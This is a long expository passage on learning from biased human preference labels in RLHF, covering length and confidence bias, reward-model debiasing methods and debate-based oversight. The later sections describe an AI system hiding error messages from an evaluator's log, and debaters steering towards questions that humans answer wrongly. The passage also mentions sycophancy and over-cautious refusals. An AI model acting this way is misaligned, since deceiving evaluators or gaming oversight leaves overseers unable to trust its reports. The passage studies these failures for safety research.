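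The result concerns the distribution of labels over many pairs, so three labels on a single pair would not reveal that pair's error rates. It also does not determine which class is which, because the same data fit a model in which A and B are swapped and every evaluator is usually wrong. Nguyen and colleagues note that a suitable constraint removes this ambiguity. The natural constraint is that evaluators are usually right, but a shared bias can make this assumption false.

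Because repeated labels are costly, Nguyen and colleagues generate extra ones from the labels on similar items. This gives the algorithm enough labels to run, but the extra labels are based on the same evaluators' judgments. If those evaluators favour longer responses, the extra labels will have the same bias.

### Three evaluators who share a length bias

Suppose the longer response is worse by 1.0 in half the pairs and better by 1.0 in the other half. Three evaluators each add 1.5 to its reward. They choose the longer response 62.2 percent of the time when it is worse and 92.4 percent of the time when it is better, so 65 percent of their labels favour the better response.

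The interface shuffles the order, and the developer fits a latent-class model to the "first" and "second" labels. Any two of these evaluators agree on 69 percent of the pairs, so c is 0.39 and the estimated accuracy is 81 percent. The evaluators agree partly because they all favor longer responses, but the model treats that agreement as evidence that they know the right answer. Three careful evaluators would agree on only 61 percent of the pairs.

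The table compares four panels. Accuracy here is the share of labels that favour the better response. A careful evaluator reaches only 73 percent because the responses in each pair are fairly close in quality.

| Panel | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three careful evaluators | 73% | 73% |
| Three with a length bonus of 1.5 | 81% | 65% |
| Three with a length bonus of 5.0 | 99% | 51% |
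| Two with a bonus of 1.5, one careful | 81% for the biased pair, 61% for the careful one | 65% and 73% |

In the last row, the model ranks the evaluators in the wrong order because the two biased evaluators agree with each other, which makes the careful one look unreliable. A developer who gave more weight to the evaluators the model rates as accurate would make the labels worse. Medical researchers face the same problem when two diagnostic tests tend to fail on the same patients. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how such dependent errors affect the estimates.

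Checking the model's fit would not expose the error, because the wrong model exactly reproduces the frequencies of all eight label patterns that three evaluators can produce. If a fourth evaluator with the same bias were added, all four would agree on 45.0 percent of the pairs, while the model predicts 43.6 percent. But this small discrepancy shows only that the pairs are not all alike. A mixture of easy and hard pairs, labelled without any bias, could produce the same discrepancy.

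A developer who already suspects a length bias can record each label as "longer" or "shorter". With three labels per pair, the model correctly finds two groups of equal size, one in which the longer response wins 62.2 percent of the comparisons and one in which it wins 92.4 percent. In the padding world, the shorter response is better in the first group. In the detail world, the longer response is better in both groups, by 0.5 in the first and 2.5 in the second. The repeated labels identify the groups, but the developer still has to decide what distinguishes them.

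### Evaluators with different biases

Differences between evaluators can reveal that at least one is biased, but not which one. Suppose the labels of three evaluators imply length coefficients of 1.5, 0 and 0.5. If the target coefficient is t, their biases are 1.5 − t, −t and 0.5 − t. The first evaluator's bias exceeds the second's by 1.5 whatever t is, because t cancels out of every difference between evaluators. The labels are therefore as consistent with t = 0, which would make the second evaluator unbiased, as with t = 1.5, which would make the first unbiased. A fourth evaluator would add one observed coefficient and one unknown bias, leaving t as uncertain as before.

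Averaging the three gives 0.67, which is correct only if their biases happen to cancel. Taking the most senior evaluator as the standard is also risky. Walter and Irwig, writing about medical observers, warn that assuming one of them makes no errors biases the error rates estimated for the others. This happens even when no evaluator is systematically biased. Treating one careful evaluator as perfect makes another seem wrong on 39 percent of these pairs instead of 27 percent.

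Developers can use disagreement between evaluators to find where trusted labels would be most useful. For instance, if evaluators disagree about length but agree about jargon, a few trusted labels on pairs with different lengths could show which evaluators to follow. Their agreement about jargon is harder to interpret, because they may all be right or all share a bias.

### Swapping the order of responses

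Controlled comparisons are more informative when we know how the target should behave. If A is better than B by 1.0, the evaluator who adds 0.4 to whichever response comes first prefers A with probability 0.802 when A is first and 0.646 when A is second. The corresponding logits are 1.4 and 0.6. Half their difference is the position bonus of 0.4, and their average is the preference of 1.0.

The developer can call the 0.4 a bias because hardly anyone would dispute that the target preference should ignore the order.

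Shuffling the order without recording it works almost as well. A then wins 72.4 percent of the time on average, which corresponds to a logit of 0.96 instead of the 1.0 the developer can recover by recording the order.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) used a similar test on reward models. The experimenters appended random confidence scores to responses from the RewardBench dataset, then compared copies of the same response with different scores. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was the chosen or the rejected one in its original pair.

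The rejected responses make this good evidence of bias. High confidence in a wrong answer is a defect, and a reward model that scored well-placed confidence highly would penalise it. If the answer is correct, a user might reasonably prefer it stated with high confidence.

### Measuring an effect and calling it a bias

The effect of length is harder to isolate because, in an ordinary pair, the longer response may also be more accurate or cover more of the question. A controlled comparison avoids this by asking evaluators to choose between a response and a longer version with the same substance. If they pick the longer version 81.8 percent of the time, the added text raises its reward by 1.5 in their judgement.

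This experiment measures an effect. Whether the effect is a bias depends on the target:

bias = effect on the observed logit − effect on the target logit

The second term is zero by definition for an order swap, but someone has to supply its value for added length. If the extra text is worth 0.5 to a reader, perhaps because it makes a difficult point easier to follow, the bias is 1.0. If it wastes the reader's time and should lower the reward by 0.3, the bias is 1.8.

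The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the padding world from the detail world. It still makes the judgement easier, because the developer no longer has to decide whether long answers in general should win. Few people would defend a bonus of 1.5 for text that repeats the previous sentence, but some would defend it for text that restates the point in simpler words.

Keeping the substance fixed is also difficult. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may make it more formal or add a new fact, and the measured effect of length then includes the effects of those changes. The study of five stylistic biases paired two rewritten versions of each response to reduce this problem.

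*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for length bias using school mathematics, where an answer can be shortened or extended without becoming wrong. The extended correct answers averaged 477 words. The paper's stated standard is that length should make no difference to the reward among equally correct answers, so that wordiness alone cannot put a wrong answer ahead of a right one. Rewards may still be related to length in general. Few people would want the wrong answer to win, but a student might well prefer a correct answer with more explanation, and the standard treats that preference as a bias too.

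### RewardExplainer and targeted rewrites

Developers who decide that a feature should not count must find it before they can try to remove its influence. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used controlled edits to find such features. They trained a language model to read two responses and describe, in ordinary language, behaviours that might explain why a reward model scored one higher.

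Each description then had to pass two tests. In the first, another language model added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward. In the second, the model removed the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. Descriptions that passed both tests became the preferred examples for a round of DPO training. On one reward model, FsfairX, the best version's descriptions passed both tests 48 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o's.

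The researchers identified six candidate biases from 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. These included padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence". Such statements can make an answer look better calibrated than it is.

The edits showed which behaviours affected the reward, but not which of them were undesirable. GPT-5.5, a language model, aggregated the candidates and kept those that seemed unrelated to quality. This is easy to judge for padding but harder for statements of uncertainty, which are valuable when accurate. A reward model trained to ignore all such statements would fail to reward the accurate ones.

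To remove the biases, He and colleagues kept the response people had preferred and inserted a bias into the rejected one. They discarded pairs in which the preferred response was no longer better, then trained the reward model on the rest. The table shows accuracy on two tests of bias. The middle columns come from models trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench: original | Ordinary data | Targeted data | JudgeBiasBench: original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
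|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the improvement. The targeted pairs made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where they added 4 to 5 points for the first two models but almost nothing for the third. General accuracy on another benchmark, JudgeBench, changed by less than 2 points.

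The targeted pairs may also cause overcorrection. The inserted feature always belongs to the losing response, so the loss keeps falling as the model penalises the feature more heavily, even after the feature's weight falls below zero. He and colleagues could test for this by inserting the same feature into the preferred response as well.

### Removing information about a named feature

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, add a penalty to training instead of new pairs. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent, so it also registers relationships that an ordinary correlation misses. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

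I(prediction; prompt and responses) − λ · I(prediction; b)

Here b is the feature to remove, such as which response is longer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither term can be calculated exactly. Fitting the labels with the usual Bradley–Terry loss increases a lower bound on the first term. For the second, a small network learns to predict b from the reward model's internal representation of the pair. The penalty is how much better, on average, the network predicts a pair's own b than the b of other pairs. Training alternates between improving this network and changing the reward model to make b harder to predict from its representation.

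DIR performed well when the researchers planted the bias. In one test, they started with 71,600 filtered pairs and added a small number, 0.7 and 1.4 percent of the training pairs, in which a bold or list-formatted version of a response was falsely marked as better than the plain version. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent of the time. DIR lowered these rates to 51.2 and 52.0 percent. Accuracy rose on three parts of RewardBench and fell from 98.3 to 93.0 percent on the fourth.

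In another test, they inserted "Yes, you are right." into 80 percent of the training examples, placing it in the preferred response 70 percent of the time. When the phrase appeared in the worse response of each test pair, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped from 86.4 to 79.7 percent, while DIR's dropped only from 87.2 to 86.2 percent.

Natural length preferences were harder to remove. On RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length was 0.53 for an ordinary reward model and 0.47 for DIR. Policies trained with DIR's rewards averaged 679 tokens per answer, compared with 754 for the starting model. Their average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2, but about three quarters of that gain came from one quiz benchmark, TriviaQA.

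A small reduction in the correlation may be the right outcome. In the earlier mix of pairs, where the longer response is better three quarters of the time, a careful evaluator picks the longer response 61.6 percent of the time. A prediction that contained no information about length would have to favour the longer response exactly half the time, so removing all of that information would also remove part of the target preference. The developer has to name the feature, as with RewardExplainer's final list, and by choosing λ implicitly decides how much of the feature's influence is legitimate.

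### When removing one bias strengthens another

Even a correct decision about length leaves other biases in place. If an evaluator's choices follow r plus a length bonus and a confidence bonus, removing the length bonus leaves r plus the confidence bonus. The policy then has one less way to raise its reward and may rely more on the others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

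Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 reward points for every 100 tokens in a response. The table gives averages over four random seeds for each setting. Stated confidence is the probability the model gives that its own answer is correct, and calibration error measures how far such probabilities are from the actual rate of correct answers.

| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
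|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the policy also became less accurate on open-ended questions and more confident in its answers. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both changes and called the penalty a success. Training without a penalty caused neither change, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible.

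It is less clear that the policy became overconfident because confidence was rewarded. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 19 percentage points larger with the strongest length penalty than with none, but lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those points and higher confidence for only 4. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models give higher scores to confident wording and that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words. This is plausible, but they did not measure whether confident answers received more reward during training or whether the policy refused more questions. The estimate of 41 percent is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 29 to 52 percent.

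A length penalty may change other features of responses. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts. Other users had judged each poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could encourage sycophancy. In their training runs, however, sycophancy did not change significantly. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a policy trained with a length penalty shifted towards over-cautious refusals.

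A proof shows that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true reward of every response. In one example, a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality. Rewarding length raises any feature that tends to accompany length in the starting model's responses, and correcting the reward model by removing the length reward lowers those features again. If the covariance between length and quality is 0.5, the correction lowers average quality by 0.5/β, where β is the drift penalty. If the covariance is −0.5, the correction raises quality by the same amount. The fixed test gives identical results in both cases because it contains no information about which responses the starting model tends to write.

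The choice of responses also matters when a developer checks whether a correction has removed the targeted bias. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. Across responses to all prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within the 64 responses to each prompt, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Selecting the best of those 64 depends only on comparisons within a prompt, and for one reward model, the correction lowered the accuracy of the selected mathematics answers from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. The correction from *One Bias After Another*, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation, brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models on general prompts, and the selected responses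 improved for four of them.

Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the trained policy's own responses, with at least two different starting models. They also recommend tracking the quality of those responses and features the correction did not target, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough of this evidence to establish that a correction had succeeded. These measurements can rule out substitution only among the features a developer chose to track. They also require an independent measure of quality. TriviaQA's known answers provided one here, but many uses of preference data lack one.

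## What assumptions about the bias can and cannot settle

A developer who has no trusted labels and no independent measure of quality can still make an assumption about the bias. The assumption can be weak, such as a limit on the bias's size, or strong, such as a full model of how the evaluator makes mistakes. Stronger assumptions let the developer infer more from the same labels, but they can do more damage if they are wrong.

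### A limit on the size of the bias

Suppose the developer assumes that bias shifts the logit of any comparison by at most 1.5 in either direction. If the observed logit for A over B is −0.5, the target logit lies between −2.0 and +1.0, so either response could be better. If the observed logit is −2.0, the target logit lies between −3.5 and −0.5, so B is better for any bias within the assumed limit. This assumption identifies the better response whenever evaluators choose one response more than 81.8 percent of the time, which corresponds to a logit of 1.5.

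Economists call this partial identification. The data and the assumption together narrow the target to a range instead of a single value. More labels make the observed logit more precise, but the range stays 3.0 wide until the developer adds a tighter assumption or another kind of data.

Knowing the direction of the bias halves the range of possible targets. If B is the longer response and the bias never favours the shorter one, an observed logit of −0.5 puts the target between −0.5 and +1.0. A majority for the shorter response now always identifies the correct winner, because the bias cannot have increased that response's share.

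In the earlier mix of pairs, the observed logit in favour of the longer response is 0.5 where the shorter one is better and 2.5 where the longer one is better. A limit of 1.5 on the bias correctly settles the second group and leaves the first open, where most labels are wrong. But a developer who trained only on the settled pairs would make the bias worse. The longer response wins in every one of them, so the training data would contain no evidence that a short response can be better. A better use of the limit is to identify the open pairs and buy trusted labels for them.

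Extra information about the evaluators may not narrow the range much. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) derives worst-case bounds for economic data that pair people's decisions with their stated preferences. If the statements only sort people into coarse groups, the bounds are tightened only by groups in which everyone with the relevant attribute made the same decision. A rough questionnaire about annotators' tastes might help a developer less than hoped for similar reasons.

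To check the limit of 1.5, a developer needs trusted labels on the pairs where the bias is likely to be largest, because the average bias is a poor guide to the maximum. Finding one kind of pair with a bias of 2.5 would refute the limit and show that some "settled" winners may be wrong, since the target could then be +0.5 when the observed logit is −2.0.

### Inferring preferences and mistakes together

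We can learn more from behaviour by modelling how mistakes arise than by assuming a limit on their size, provided that the mistakes leave recognisable traces. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such a model for people who may have false beliefs or give in to temptation.

The simulated person takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(α · expected utility), so a low α means more random choices. The model represents false beliefs through the probabilities the person assigns to facts, such as whether a shop is open. It represents temptation through hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and steps of one day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days is worth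 $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when day 30 comes.

In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch was closer to where she started, so a simple wish for doughnuts does not explain her route. If we assume she knows the area, either her choices are very random or she set out for the café without foreseeing the temptation. In the second case, she values the café more than the doughnuts, but not enough to walk past them. Without that assumption, she might also have wanted doughnuts all along and not known that the nearer branch was open.

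Evans and colleagues' program weights each combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting and randomness by how well it predicts the observed path. They gave it three trips by one person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one reaching the café by a detour that avoided the shop. The program assigned a 59 percent probability to the person preferring the café. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café trip only as a random slip.

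Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent thought that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with their model, but the evidence is weak. Their margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split, and the usual calculation for 50 yes-or-no answers gives a margin of 14. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of a single trip. The experiments show that people can explain choices this way, but not that the explanations are right. Evans and colleagues themselves want a better standard than human judgement.

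The inference depends on which mistakes are assumed to be possible. It succeeds because Alice's temptation grows as she approaches the shop, whereas a stable preference for doughnuts would have sent her to the nearer branch. An evaluator who gives longer answers a constant bonus shows no such change in behavior. An evaluator's errors would be easier to infer if they varied with something that should not matter, such as whether a mistake appears in the first paragraph or the last.

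A developer could check a model of this kind by using it to predict new behaviour, such as whether Alice orders from the café in advance when she can. Correct predictions would support the model's account of how she chooses. Someone would still have to decide that her plan, rather than her choice at the shop door, represents what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour cannot supply this kind of normative assumption.

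### When a known irrationality helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the observer knows exactly how the person is irrational.

Their clearest example is a simulated driver who has to merge between two cars. The driver has one of four possible sets of goals, and the observer starts by giving each a probability of 25 percent. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer learned almost nothing, because every driver merged similarly. Planning only three steps ahead revealed more about the driver's goals, because drivers who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. The observer's probability for the true goals rose to 50 percent, as a geometric average.

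Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small, randomly generated decision problems. For seven of them, 30 steps of irrational behaviour were more informative than 30 steps of rational behaviour for at least one strength of the irrationality. At other strengths, especially extreme ones, irrational behaviour was often less informative. The simulations therefore show that irrationality can help, but not that it usually does.

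A similar effect exists for comparisons. The information a label gives about a reward difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the evaluator picks a given response, so it is largest when the choice is close. If a short response is better than a long one by 4.0, a careful evaluator picks it 98.2 percent of the time, and nearly every label is the same. An evaluator with a length bonus of 1.5 picks it 92.4 percent of the time, and each label is about four times as informative. This helps only a developer who already knows the size of the bonus and can subtract it. When the long response is better by 4.0, the bonus makes each label less informative.

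The advantage disappears when the model of the bias is wrong. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically irrational behaviour as rational apart from random noise, their estimates were sometimes worse than if they had ignored the behaviour. In one simulated grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a larger, more distant one. An observer who assumes the person is rational apart from random noise concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger.

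An approximate model of the bias was often good enough. Knowing the type of irrationality but not its strength usually gave better estimates than assuming random noise, and so did assuming the wrong one of two kinds of short-sightedness. An approximate correction also helps in the length example. If a developer assumes a bonus of 1.0 when the true bonus is 1.5, the observed logit of −0.5 becomes +0.5, which is half the target strength but gives the right winner. Correcting for random flips at a 20 percent rate changed the same logit to −0.87.

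All of this assumes that the developer knows the type of irrationality from a source other than the behaviour. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because checking the method on real people would require knowing what they truly want. An experimenter could avoid this problem by paying participants for points in a game, so that the reward is known, and recording how they depart from the best strategy. The developer would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when they judge responses.

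### A different rationality for each label

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply a cruder model of irrationality directly to preference labels. They start from a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(β · [r(A) − r(B)])

Here β is the evaluator's assumed rationality, unrelated to the drift penalty in DPO. At β = 0 every choice is a coin toss whatever the rewards, so a label with a low β has little influence on training. Developers normally use one β for all labels. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model for D, the probability that a particular choice reflects a cognitive bias, and set

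β = σ(k · (θ − D))

On their larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A label with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.998 and one with D = 0.6 has a β of 0.002, so in practice the formula works much like a filter.

The test questions came from two collections designed to trigger known biases. One famous question describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second answer, although it cannot be more likely than the first. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to one correct and one biased answer, then created labels that marked the biased answer as better three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels and a language model on the reward model's scores.

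The table shows how often the trained model chose the correct answer on CogBias, the larger collection, which has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Before this training, the model was right 42.4 percent of the time.

| Correct to biased labels | β fixed at 1 | β set for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Changing a fixed β made no difference. With three biased labels for each correct one, training sets σ(βd) to 0.25, where d is the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. This gives d = −1.1 at β = 1 and d = −2.2 at β = 0.5, so the biased answer wins either way. For the correct answer to win, its single label must have a β more than three times that of each biased label.

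An experiment on the smaller collection, BRU, supports this explanation. When β depended only on how likely the question was to trigger a bias, the model was right 9.4 percent of the time, about the same as with a fixed β. When β depended on the chosen answer, accuracy rose to 54.6 percent. Distrusting every label on a difficult question doesn't change the majority answer, just as symmetric flips don't. The BRU test set has only 21 questions, but the difference is large.

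The new information comes from the judge, which the method assumes is competent. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge recognised the biased answer more than 85 percent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four on which the judge was right less than 55 percent of the time. On CogBias, Horter and colleagues used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed those scores. They also tuned k and θ on validation questions with known answers. Both steps rely on a small set of trusted labels, although Horter and colleagues describe the system as learning without privileged information about the bias.

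They report that the method tolerates a noisier judge because, when they added noise to the scores, correct labels still had a higher average β than biased ones. However, they did not train new models on the noisier scores, and a slightly higher β is not enough when biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one.

No human made the labels in these experiments, and every question had a correct answer. To flag a choice between two essays as biased by length, a judge would need to know how much the extra length is worth, which is what the developer was trying to find out. An AI judge that prefers flattery, as the judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues did, might not flag a flattering choice. A developer can check the assumption by comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted labels separately for each type of bias, since the judge's average accuracy doesn't show which types it misses.

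### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

Some errors occur because the evaluator cannot see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an AI system that installs software while the evaluator reads only a log. The system can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

Suppose a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5 to the user, a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, and no attempt is worth 0. An evaluator who sees nothing about the installation in the log thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure and a 90 percent chance that the system never tried, which gives an expected value of −0.6. The hidden failure looks 4.4 better than the visible one, although it is 1.0 worse. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system hides errors, so hiding them appears to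 be the better policy, and RLHF rewards it. The incentive would disappear only if the evaluator were more than 83 percent sure that a log with no mention of the installation meant a hidden failure.

In the terms of the two-world argument, the bias b is an outcome's apparent value minus its true value. Here b is +5.4. The evaluator reasons sensibly from the log and wants exactly what the user wants, but the labels are still systematically wrong.

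Lang and colleagues prove that such training fails in at least one of two ways whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy does not look best. One is deceptive inflation, where the evaluator overestimates the policy's results more than before. The other is overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating its results. For example, if successful installations normally produce no output and the evaluator suspects that silence means the system did not try, the system learns to produce long logs that the user does not want.

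The proof is short if what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. For any policy, apparent value minus true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The definitions concern the evaluator's errors, so they apply whether or not the system intends to deceive anyone.

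If the developer knows what the evaluator believes after each observation, training can credit the label to the believed outcome instead of the actual one. Even then, the comparisons may not determine the reward. Suppose that after seeing a log that shows success, the evaluator thinks there is an 80 percent chance of an ordinary installation and a 20 percent chance of one with error messages switched off. If the comparisons imply an average value of 10, both outcomes could be worth 10. But the ordinary installation could also be worth 5 and the other 30, because 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 is also 10. A policy trained on the second set of values would switch off the error messages.

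Lang and colleagues describe exactly what the comparisons leave unknown. Let G list the true value of every possible course of events, and let the matrix B contain the evaluator's beliefs, so that BG is the expected value the evaluator assigns to each observation. Comparisons determine BG up to a constant. Any change to G that B maps to zero leaves every choice probability the same, so comparisons cannot rule it out. The only such changes that matter are those that could also arise from adding up rewards over individual steps. Some exist in the example with hidden errors, but none exist in the example with long logs, so there the comparisons determine the values up to a constant.

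Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated evaluators with known beliefs. Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four settings, while training that accounted for the beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the reward was still ambiguous in theory, and they attribute the success to luck. They also prove that when the reward is not ambiguous, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

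No real evaluator assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the evaluator thinks each is present. In an early experiment they describe, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, their rewards become evidence that grasping is good.

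This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. Suppose an evaluator believes that every tidy program is correct and every untidy one is wrong. The feedback then reveals the combined value of tidiness and correctness but not how much each contributes. A single program that the evaluator believes to be tidy but wrong would separate the two. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the believed combinations of features span all the combinations that can occur. They also show that a developer can replace the exact belief model with a broader one that can represent everything the exact one can, provided the broader model leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the broader model from the internal representations of a large AI model but have not tested the idea.

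Both works assume that the evaluator's error lies in beliefs about what happened, that the developer can describe those beliefs, and that the evaluator's values are otherwise the target. The first assumption is easier to check than most assumptions about bias, because a developer can ask evaluators whether the installation succeeded and compare their answers with the complete record. Agreement would not rule out a bias toward long responses, because an evaluator can know exactly what a response contains and still overvalue its length.

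### Debate with limited errors in unknown places

Another approach is to assume only that errors are rare, whatever their cause. Hilton and Irving propose this for debate in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). In debate, two AI systems argue about a question too hard for people to answer directly, and narrow the argument to smaller questions that people can answer. Human biases can make those answers systematically wrong, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*.

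Suppose Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Hilton and Irving assume that people answer at most a share ε of the smaller questions wrongly, without assuming which ones. They then let Bob replace the human answers to up to that share of the questions with any answers he likes. If Alice's case for a false statement depends on questions that people get wrong, Bob can substitute the right answers. He can also replace correct answers, so Alice needs a case that survives any replacement within the limit. If both debaters have unlimited ability, she wins exactly when such a case exists.

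This rule limits only how many questions the errors affect, so unlike the correction for random flips, it allows them all to point the same way. The length-biased evaluator's usual answer is wrong on a quarter of the pairs in the earlier mix, so ε would have to be 0.25. Bob could then rewrite a quarter of the answers, and few arguments might still hold.

The assumption also depends on which questions the developer counts. Suppose people answer 1 percent of ordinary questions wrongly. Debaters trained to win may learn to steer towards those questions, so that people answer most of the questions in a debate wrongly. The developer could instead measure ε on the questions that arise in debates, which are easy to record once the debaters are trained. But then the assumption requires people to answer 99 percent of these questions correctly, even though the debaters have an incentive to choose questions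 that people get wrong.

Counting ordinary questions also gives Bob a lot of power. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai pointed out that the answers relevant to one statement may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers. If there are a million equally likely questions and ε is 1 percent, Bob can rewrite 10,000 answers. If the statement depends on only 50 answers, he can rewrite all 50, and Alice cannot prove anything that rests on human judgement. This assumes that Bob chooses his questions after seeing the statement.

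Hilton and Irving also sketch a way to apply the rule in practice, since Bob cannot list every question he rejects. The developer saves a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asks the copy whether to reject each question, resetting it every time so its answers stay consistent. Asking it random questions shows whether it rejects more than the allowed share. The copy would have to anticipate much of the debate before it begins. Hilton and Irving do not yet know how to avoid that, and no experiments have tested the proposal.

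Wei Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε for questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise can sometimes provide more accurate answers for comparison. If 300 randomly chosen answers all matched those of such a team, and the team was right, a developer could be about 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent. This check again requires trusted labels and a sample from the right set of questions. Irving also suggested raising ε until debate stops making progress on useful work, then lowering it slightly. That would find the largest ε at which debate remains useful, but it would not test whether people's errors stay within it.
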